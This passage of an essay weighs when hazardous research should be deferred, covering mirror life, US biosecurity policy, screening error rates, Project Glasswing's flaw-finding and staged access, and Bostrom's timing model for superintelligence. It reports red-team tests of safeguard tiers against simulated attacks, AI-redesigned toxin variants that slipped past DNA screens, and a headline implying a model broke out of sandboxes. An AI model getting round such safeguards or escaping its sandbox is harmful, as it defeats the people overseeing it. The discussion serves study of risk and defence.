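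Zhu also thinks that restrictions would hold back drug development. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, and researchers are developing dozens of them as drug candidates for cancer, infections and other diseases. A mirror ribosome could greatly speed up that work. Zhu compares early limits to banning gene cloning long before it led to synthetic insulin. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because scientists did pause some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and synthetic insulin was still developed after they resumed the work under safety guidelines.

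Adamala and colleagues would prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients, but they do not want to restrict mirror molecules in general. The main disagreement is over the intermediate steps. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one outside a cell if its makers never put it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

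Zhu proposes waiting until scientists assemble the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. He expects there to be time for regulation after that checkpoint, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. RAND disagrees, arguing in its July 2026 strategy that adapting the rules as the science develops offers little protection because there are few reliable early warning signs. Homeland Security News Wire summarizes the strategy in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

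It can be hard to tell whether scientists have reached a checkpoint. In the same month, Adamala's laboratory announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell assembled from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) called it a major breakthrough. But the cells are not self-sufficient, and in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, Adamala said they were "obviously not living". Zhu could reasonably say that his checkpoint is still ahead, and his critics could reply that SpudCell is the warning it was meant to provide.

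The time available may be shorter than scientists thought in 2024. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that the geneticist George Church, who signed the warning, considers SpudCell and his own laboratory's work on how cells build proteins significant advances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could help create a mirror bacterium much sooner, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

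Institutions have started to act, but most of their measures are not binding. The Straits Times reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium and that a United Nations scientific board described the risks as extraordinarily high. The article's writers, who helped host a conference on the subject in Singapore in September 2026, say scientists still have no consensus on how far short of a mirror bacterium research should stop, since the same techniques lead to useful drugs. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid.

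### Lines that developers and governments draw

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for AI models that could help people produce non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

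A laboratory has a much stronger reason to defer work that creates hazardous knowledge than work that repeats what is already known. When a model explains how to make a known weapon, the knowledge already exists, and the developer can limit the danger by refusing requests and blocking suspicious users. If a model helps to design a novel weapon, refusing the next request does not remove the knowledge it has created.

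However, the thresholds apply to models, while a deferral rule has to sort tasks. A model above CB-2 could rewrite the imaginary laboratory's records software without creating any hazardous knowledge, and a model below it could still come across a dangerous mechanism. The thresholds also measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon, but the laboratory's staff are looking for a drug.

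The US government sorts research proposals under its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment. The government will not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if the research could seriously harm society. The ban covers creating mirror organisms. Research that merely could lead to a listed outcome needs a recommendation from an independent review body, which should reply within 90 days where practicable.

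Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. A test based on outcomes can catch dangerous work on an organism nobody thought to list. But it requires researchers to predict what their work will produce, which raises Popper's difficulty again.

The policy would also do little to restrict the imaginary laboratory's search. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, and by then the laboratory may already have the hazardous knowledge on its computers. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country or organization of concern is involved. Institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

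### Two kinds of mistake

A laboratory can err by deferring harmless tasks or by running hazardous ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose it considers 1,000 tasks, of which 10 would produce hazardous knowledge, and its screen flags 90 per cent of the hazardous tasks and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The screen would flag 9 hazardous tasks and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged tasks would be hazardous. If 1 task in 1,000 were hazardous, that share would fall to about 2 per cent.

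Whether the laboratory should defer all 59 flagged tasks depends on how bad the hazards are. In the earlier timing example, a hazardous search added a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in its first year, and a year of its benefits was enough to offset a 0.2 per cent chance. A flagged task with a 15 per cent chance of being hazardous therefore adds, on average, about a 0.08 per cent chance of catastrophe. Leaving misalignment risk aside, the laboratory loses more by waiting than it gains, so it should not defer a task because of the flag alone.

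Suppose experts then review the flagged tasks, recognize 90 per cent of the hazardous ones and wrongly keep 10 per cent of the harmless ones flagged. About 8 hazardous and 5 harmless tasks remain flagged, and their average hazard rises to about 0.31 per cent a year. If that hazard halves every three years, waiting about two years makes sense. The two checks together miss about 2 of the 10 hazardous tasks. If the experts are worried by the same features that triggered the screen, they will clear fewer harmless tasks than this.

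When the possible harm is much greater, even a small chance of it is enough to justify deferring a project. A 15 per cent chance that the project would lead to something like a mirror bacterium would be ample reason to wait.

The 90 per cent catch rate is the least reliable number in the example. To measure it, the laboratory would need a large set of tasks it knew were hazardous, and it might learn about a missed one only after someone had misused the result. Researchers who want to start work also have a reason to describe it as harmless. Under the American policy, researchers first assess their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe.

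### Narrowing a task

The laboratory can often change a flagged task instead of postponing it. The biological search looks for any undescribed mechanism, but the staff could ask a more specific question, such as whether blocking one known protein slows one disease. The answer would be much less useful to an attacker, but the laboratory would lose the chance of surprising discoveries that made the broad search attractive.

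An AI system could also stop before the work reaches sensitive detail. For mirror biology, Adamala and colleagues suggest allowing work on individual molecules but not on a complete genome. Nonlinear's guide lists developing only a subset of the information as a possible response to a hazard. For example, an AI system could report which biological process a treatment should target without generating the sequences that would alter that process. This reduces the data hazard, but the general idea may still be dangerous.

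Reviewing intermediate results helps when the danger appears gradually. Under the American policy, researchers whose work may have become dangerous must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An AI system might go from a harmless result to a dangerous one overnight, so the laboratory would have to make the system stop at fixed points and wait for a person to approve the next step. Once a reviewer recognizes a danger, the laboratory has to keep the result sealed and protect it.

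Sometimes researchers can study the danger without creating it. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has proposed experiments to test whether antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria and whether immune systems would recognize them. None of these experiments would bring anyone closer to building a mirror bacterium. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, while the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Fady told Ireland that the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check" with funding and a laboratory. According to The Straits Times, nobody can settle some of the larger questions, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones in the wild, without making the bacteria.

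## Whether defences mature while the research waits

If the imaginary laboratory postpones its biological search, defences have to improve before the staff run it. The staff do not yet know what the search would find, so they can only wait for defences that work without that knowledge.

### Defences that do not need the threat to be known

Air filters and well-fitting respirators catch virus-carrying particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus. Far-UVC lamps emit short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes and appears to be much gentler on skin and eyes than the light from older germicidal lamps. Governments and building owners can put all of these in place before the laboratory finds anything. They would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including natural ones, but would do little against diseases that spread through food or insects.

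*Memory-safe* programming languages offer similar protection for software. They prevent a whole class of mistakes in how programs use memory, so nobody has to find those mistakes one by one. If the laboratory picks such a language for its current code rewrite, that work will strengthen the computers that would later have to guard the results of the search.

Other defences, such as a vaccine against a virus or a patch for a flaw, cannot be made until the threat is known. As the timing example showed, delaying research to wait for these defences does not shorten the period of danger.

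People can, however, prepare part of some defences in advance. With an mRNA vaccine, the factories, the delivery chemistry and the trial procedures can exist before the disease does, and only the genetic sequence has to be added. If better preparation let defences halve the hazard every eighteen months after the discovery instead of every three years, the lifetime hazard in the timing example would fall from about 2.2 to about 1.1 per cent. The laboratory could therefore gain by delaying the research until the factories are ready, even though the vaccine must come after the discovery.

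Screening DNA orders is another mixed case. Companies that make DNA compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. This can block many uses of a new finding, because someone who wants to modify a dangerous virus usually has to obtain the virus first. But the gene the Australian researchers added to mousepox was an ordinary immune gene, and a company that looks only for dangerous sequences would have had little reason to stop an order for it. Companies can also check who the customer is, which they can do without knowing the threat.

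All of these defences cost money, and private buyers have too little reason to pay for them. A landlord who installs far-UVC lamps pays the whole bill, while much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would otherwise have infected. Governments may therefore have to pay for much of this protection.

### Whether a finding helps attackers or defenders more

Some research improves defences, so postponing it could leave people less safe. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for judging whether publishing a finding would do more to promote misuse or to prevent it.

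A publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. It also helps them less if they cannot use it, perhaps because they lack skills and equipment that it does not provide. The attackers who gain most are capable enough to apply the finding but not to make it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". AI may widen this zone by helping less capable people apply what they read.

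Telling defenders about a problem helps more if they didn't already know about it and if many people would then work on a solution. An effective solution also has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but faulty door locks have to be fixed one at a time.

Software flaws do well on most of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less. These are good reasons to publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

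Other fields lack some of these advantages. There is still no HIV vaccine, even though researchers have worked on the problem for decades and know the virus very well. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps people build a bomb but doesn't help them build better shelters.

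Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over the release of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest versions and released the model in stages. Two master's students at Brown University replicated it and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. One of them cited the much shorter delays customary before disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such comparisons were often misleading, because much AI misuse exploits human habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

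Their framework deals with publishing a finding, whereas a laboratory that defers a search has decided not to produce one. The framework's questions still help staff predict what would happen if the finding got out. A search for software flaws produces knowledge that people can use to fix them. But the biological search could reveal a weakness in the human immune system, which doctors cannot replace with a corrected version.

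### Claude Mythos and the head start for defenders

Even in software, finding a flaw protects people only if somebody fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

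The model soon found flaws that people had overlooked for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. In a May update, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws in these projects, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and some patches had probably gone uncounted. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

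By October, surveyed partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the total at about 135,000 including Anthropic's own discoveries, and says that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. That is about 7 per cent of the flaws found. The true share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched, as Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

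Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings looks worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in early November, but only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, nearly 12,000 findings had been added but only 15 fixes. Most of the findings are not yet public, and many may be minor or mistaken. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic by other means, so the record probably misses some fixes.

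The model's own severity ratings were often too high, which makes it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes 27 flaws with official catalogue numbers. The model rated eight of them critical, but outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings.

Well-staffed organizations did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker at finding flaws, patched more than 2,100 of them in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

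When a software maker issues a patch, its customers still have to install it. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to do so. A security manager quoted in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* points out that customers don't install patches any faster when software makers produce them faster. A hospital, for example, may have to test each update on old equipment before it can risk an interruption. A patch can even make such places less safe until they install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

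### Widening access in stages

Anthropic gradually let more people use the model's abilities. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, explained how the company would let customers benefit without direct access to the model. A security product might run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of suggested patches, so the customer would have no way to ask for an attack.

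Since October, vetted users have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The broadest is open to regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Todd reports that Anthropic tested the levels on simulated multi-stage attacks. With its public safeguards, the model blocked every attempt at the first prompt. At the broadest vetted level, it blocked 46 of 50 attempts. At the next level, meant for authorized attack testing, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Protection at that level depends almost entirely on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do.

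OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" on its cybersecurity scale. When the rollout began in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

It is hard to tell how much of a head start these restrictions gave defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close on at least one measure. ITPro reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. Security specialist Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project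 Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he also complained that the company had not released enough detail for outsiders to understand why so few flaws were patched.

Later evidence suggests a modest advantage. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays a claim from an unnamed security firm that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by all the other leading models it tested. Each of the remaining five in six had therefore been found by at least one of those models.

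Anthropic expects undisclosed software flaws to stay secret for less time than before. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, and that AI also helps write fixes. It will agree on longer schedules for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

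Attackers have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only 2 of the 442 it traced to Anthropic. The head start may have helped, but attackers also have plenty of older flaws to choose from.

This experience is an argument against deferring searches for software flaws in general. The flaws are already in the code, attackers may find them, and defenders cannot remove them without looking. But it also shows that searches can quickly find more flaws than maintainers can fix. A developer could reasonably search only as fast as maintainers can make repairs, starting with the most important programs. Anthropic already agrees on a workable rate with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports.

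### Proteins that slipped past the screen

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found a similar gap in the screening of DNA orders and narrowed it before they announced it. They described the work in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025).

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into nearly the same shape, so AI design tools can rewrite much of a toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its function. A screening program that looks for sequences similar to the original toxin may miss the new version.

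Wittmann and colleagues used openly available design tools to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. They did not physically make any of the proteins. They then ran the variants through four screening programs of the kind DNA companies use. The programs were good at spotting the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

The researchers kept the problem secret and worked with the makers of the screening programs on a fix. On average, the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 3 per cent they missed would be harmful, because computer predictions that a protein will work are often wrong.

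Wittmann and colleagues published the general result but not everything needed to repeat it. They placed sensitive data and methods with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may see them. Applicants must say who they are and why they need the material, and access to the more sensitive parts is more tightly controlled.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, defenders were unusually well placed in this case. A fix existed, and a few software makers could deliver it to companies that handle a large part of the world's DNA orders. The fix does not help when a company does not screen its orders, or when someone owns a machine that prints DNA without checking the sequence.

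The work also complicates the division between defences that need a known threat and those that do not. The improved screen covers redesigned versions of many proteins, including some nobody has designed yet. But researchers had to discover the weakness before they could correct it, so a rule that deferred all research on evading biological safeguards would have left the weakness in place.

### Choosing the order of advances

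*Differential technology development* means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. Bostrom introduced the idea in the early 2000s. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as a better containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects. Substitutes offer the same benefit with less risk, as when solar power replaces coal.

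Governments can change the order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive by speeding up the protective one, slowing down the dangerous one, or both. Deferral slows the dangerous technology by delaying particular research tasks. If far-UVC lamps are five years away and extra funding could make them available in two, the laboratory could defer its research for three fewer years.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a recent case for speeding up defences in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals. It argues that AI progress depends heavily on what people build first. A general-purpose model can help design viruses or detect them, and it improves fastest where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check. Someone who releases a useful dataset or funds a neglected project may therefore be able to speed up a defence enough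 that it arrives before the matching threat.

IFP recommends different strategies for different fields. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI abilities almost as quickly as attackers can, so speeding up defence may be enough. The slow patching under Project Glasswing suggests this holds for a company like Mozilla but much less for a small hospital. IFP thinks parts of biology favour the attacker, because a pandemic can spread faster than anyone can deploy protection. It wants faster work on far-UVC and flexible vaccine platforms in those areas, along with controls on dangerous abilities, starting with requiring DNA suppliers to check orders and customers.

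The institute also warns against building defences too early. Programmers can prove mathematically that software is free of certain kinds of error. Doing this for all critical infrastructure would be enormously expensive today, but better AI may soon make it cheap. In such cases IFP would prepare, for example by fixing slow government purchasing, and watch for when the work becomes affordable. It calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which governments could use to stockpile protective equipment or start testing sewage for new pathogens.

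IFP can point to successes such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months. IFP puts that at more than ten times the normal speed. But the programme began with a known virus that was already killing people. It is much harder to raise money for protection against a disease that does not exist, and the case for waiting depends on that kind of protection.

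IFP doesn't propose deferring research, and it criticizes the original idea of differential technology development for focusing on risks and neglecting the value of progress. Still, its argument supports deferral in one respect, because if the order of advances matters and people can influence it, holding back one dangerous search is a legitimate way to change that order, as long as somebody is working on the defence.

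### When defensive research is itself dangerous

A sceptic could object that the laboratory would only exchange one source of hazardous knowledge for another. Wittmann and colleagues had to learn how to get dangerous proteins past the screen in order to improve it. A list of unpatched flaws helps attackers as well as the people who must fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *transferability* and give an example from AI. The developers of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that people could learn to detect it, used their detector to filter out the fakes it recognized, leaving those that were harder to catch.

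The objection is strongest for defences that depend on knowing the threat. Researchers who want a vaccine against a modified virus may be tempted to make the virus. A defensive purpose does not make the results harder to steal, so the laboratory should ask the same questions about this work as about any other risky search, and it may have to defer some defensive projects too.

Defences that work against many threats depend much less on dangerous knowledge. An engineer can test an air filter with salt particles, a far-UVC lamp with a harmless microbe, and the fit of a respirator without inventing a pathogen. Studying these defences also gives an attacker little help, because knowing how a filter works does not enable them to get a virus through it. Far-UVC and filtration research can therefore go ahead while the biological search waits.

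When defenders do need sensitive knowledge, they can often share the protection without sharing all of the knowledge behind it. DNA companies can install an updated screening program without learning how to design a toxin that the old version would have missed. This works best when a few trusted organizations can apply the fix for everyone. If thousands of hospitals each have to understand the threat to respond to it, the knowledge will not stay secret.

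### What can wait for better AI

Perhaps the laboratory could wait for AI to build the defences. If future systems are much better at research, they might design in days a filter or vaccine that would take people years today, and preparing now would then be a waste.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a broad version of this idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. They list new weapons of mass destruction among the challenges. Some people think the only urgent task is to make advanced AI do what its makers intend, since it could then help with everything else.

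MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. People can reasonably leave a problem until later if it will become pressing only after more capable AI can help, and if starting late loses nothing important. But some dangers may arrive before that help does. Some opportunities to act also close early, for instance when a group gains enough power to block rules that everyone would have accepted beforehand. And work that depends on institutions or physical construction can take a long time however good the advice is.

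Their distinction suggests a way to divide the work on biological defences. Designing a specific vaccine can wait, because nobody knows the target and later AI will probably be better at it. Work on factories, ventilation systems and agreements between governments should start now. An AI system might improve the design of a far-UVC lamp overnight, but electricians would still have to install the lamps in schools and hospitals. The patching figures support the same conclusion, since AI made finding flaws much faster and the people who had to check and install the fixes became the bottleneck.

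More capable AI could also make it easier for everyone else to carry out the laboratory's search. If the ability to find a dangerous mechanism spreads in the same year as the ability to design a defence, there may be no time to build the defence. The laboratory therefore cannot count on later AI for protection that takes years to deploy.

### Conditions that could end a deferral

A laboratory that says it will wait "until defences are adequate" may never resume, because someone can always describe a threat that would get through. It could also resume whenever it likes, because nobody has defined what adequate means. Staff can avoid both problems by choosing conditions that outsiders can check. For the biological search, they might choose conditions like these, with thresholds that are only examples:

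- Independent testers spend three months trying to steal a decoy file from the network that would hold the results, and fail.
- Testers send disguised orders for dangerous DNA to every supplier in the region, and the suppliers stop at least 95 per cent of them.
- In an exercise, a vaccine maker starts with an unfamiliar genetic sequence and has doses ready for a clinical trial within sixty days.
- Hospitals in the region hold enough reusable respirators for all their staff.

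All of these measure protection that is in place, since designs and promises would not stop an attack. Such measurements are also practical. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The laboratory could learn from a repeat of that test whether screening had improved.

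The staff also have to avoid waiting for conditions that only the search could satisfy. If they wait for a vaccine against whatever the search finds, they will wait forever. They could instead wait for a faster way of making vaccines, which can be developed before the search.

Past pauses in risky biology mostly ended when officials adopted new rules. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. It lasted about a year, while governments worked out how to oversee the research. In October 2014, the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it published a new review process. These endings were easy to observe, but a review process doesn't provide vaccines or air filters. If a laboratory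 ended its own pause on the same basis, the public might be no better protected than before.

A developer that sets its own condition also has a reason to decide that it has met it. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards", which it had yet to develop. Claude Fable 5 made the Mythos 5 model broadly available with cybersecurity requests blocked, and its system card is from the same month. The new safeguards may have been good enough, but Anthropic had not specified a test for them in the announcement, so outsiders could not know in advance what would count as good enough. The October results for the three access levels are closer to what a checkable condition requires, although Anthropic ran those tests itself.

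Someone other than the laboratory should therefore judge whether the condition has been met, and the laboratory should set a date to review it. If DNA suppliers stop 5 per cent of the disguised orders this year and 60 per cent next year, waiting longer makes sense. If the figure is still 5 per cent after two years, the staff can try to get the missing work funded, choose a different safeguard, or admit that they must choose between running the search now and never running it.

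## What postponement costs

While the imaginary laboratory waits for screening and vaccines to improve, people fall ill with diseases that its biological search might have helped treat. This loss has several parts, some of which can grow as the wait gets longer, although the timing rule represented it as a single number, b.

### Patients who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A single drug search could prevent only a small fraction of these deaths, but a good new drug can still save many thousands of lives a year.

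A dangerous finding is hard to withdraw once it has spread, but a patient's death during the delay is just as irreversible. Delaying the search by three years deprives patients of three years of treatment and spares everyone three years of exposure to the hazard. Irreversibility therefore doesn't favour either choice, and the staff have to compare how many people each is likely to kill. Deaths from a late drug are fairly predictable once doctors know what the drug does, while misuse will probably kill no one but might kill ten million people. Someone who gives extra weight to very large disasters may still prefer to wait because of the disaster's size, rather than its permanence.

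Postponing the search by three years may delay the drug by more or less than three years. Bostrom points out that many medical advances must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. A better AI system might speed up the later steps and make up some of the lost time. If the research team breaks up during the wait, the delay will be longer. The hazard can begin on the day the search ends, because someone who steals the results can misuse them without running a clinical trial.

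### Dangers that the research would have reduced

The search might also protect people from dangers unrelated to misuse, such as a natural epidemic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a similar example, in which developing some biological capability briefly raises the risk of a biological disaster but permanently lowers it afterwards.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to measure this cost for superintelligence. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. The paper assumes that each year of delay lets safety researchers cut the existential risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. It compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of other existential risks. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001 percentage points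 a year, and the risk from natural pandemics at a tenth of that. The one-point figure is a rough guess, but it would have to be hundreds of times too high for these dangers to justify hurrying. The paper concludes that the strongest argument for speed is that an aligned superintelligence might help control the dangers from other new technologies, including synthetic biology.

A laboratory that postpones one search gives up only the protection that search would have provided, which is usually very little. Exceptions include research into a virus that is already spreading and searches for flaws in software that hospitals already use.

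### Lost practice and a growing backlog

People learn to handle dangerous research partly by doing it. A review board that has never judged a real finding may be slow or careless with its first one, and staff who have never sealed a result may forget where the backups are. Bostrom similarly argues that pausing AI development would give the world no chance to adapt to living with weaker systems first. The laboratory can keep its reviewers in practice with less hazardous searches and drills that use decoy findings, but drills can only include dangers that somebody has already imagined.

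Postponed tasks also accumulate. Suppose laboratories propose 50 searches a year that have to wait, and expert reviewers can handle 60 a year. After five years, 250 searches are waiting. If the condition is met that day, the reviewers will still receive 50 new proposals a year, so they can clear only ten old ones a year and will need 25 years to finish. The laboratories would be pressing them to approve everything long before then.

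If the laboratories ran all 250 searches at once, vaccine makers might have to respond to several dangerous findings in the same month. AI systems will probably have improved by then, so a search that takes a week today might take an hour. Bostrom describes the same problem for AI as a whole. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap forward when the pause ends, which would be riskier than steady progress.

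The laboratories could avoid the rush by releasing tasks gradually, starting with those that offer the most benefit for the least hazard. The last tasks would then wait longer, so it is better to defer only a few. Bostrom also warns that a brief pause can become a permanent ban, and that a pause that comes too early and achieves nothing will make people less willing to pause again when it matters.

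### The case for risky surgery

In his paper, Bostrom argues in detail that long delays in launching superintelligence can cause more deaths than they prevent. When to launch superintelligence is a far bigger decision than when to run one search. He takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts only the interests of people alive now, and leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

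Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without treatment. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life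 expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97.1 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people had only 60 years with success and 40 without it, the threshold would be 33.3 per cent.

The next model allows the launch to be delayed. Safety work reduces the risk that the launch kills everyone by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a rate of about 1 in 40 per year. Suppose the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and has reached about 18.6 per cent. At that point, safety work adds about 27.5 years to the average person's life expectancy per year of waiting, and the year of waiting itself adds one more. But the chance of dying before the launch, and missing the long life that would probably have followed, subtracts about 28.5 years. The gains and losses are equal, so this is the best time to launch despite the remaining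 risk.

The table gives some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different levels of risk today.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
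| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, most people would die before the wait did them any good.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions. With a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay drops to 6.7 years. It goes back up to 8.4 years if extra years matter less to people who already expect to live a long time.

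Safety work may also go much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the following year, after which progress slows again. If the risk is 50 per cent today, the best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years, which is as long as the fast progress lasts. If people could also choose when the system arrives, they would do best to have it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

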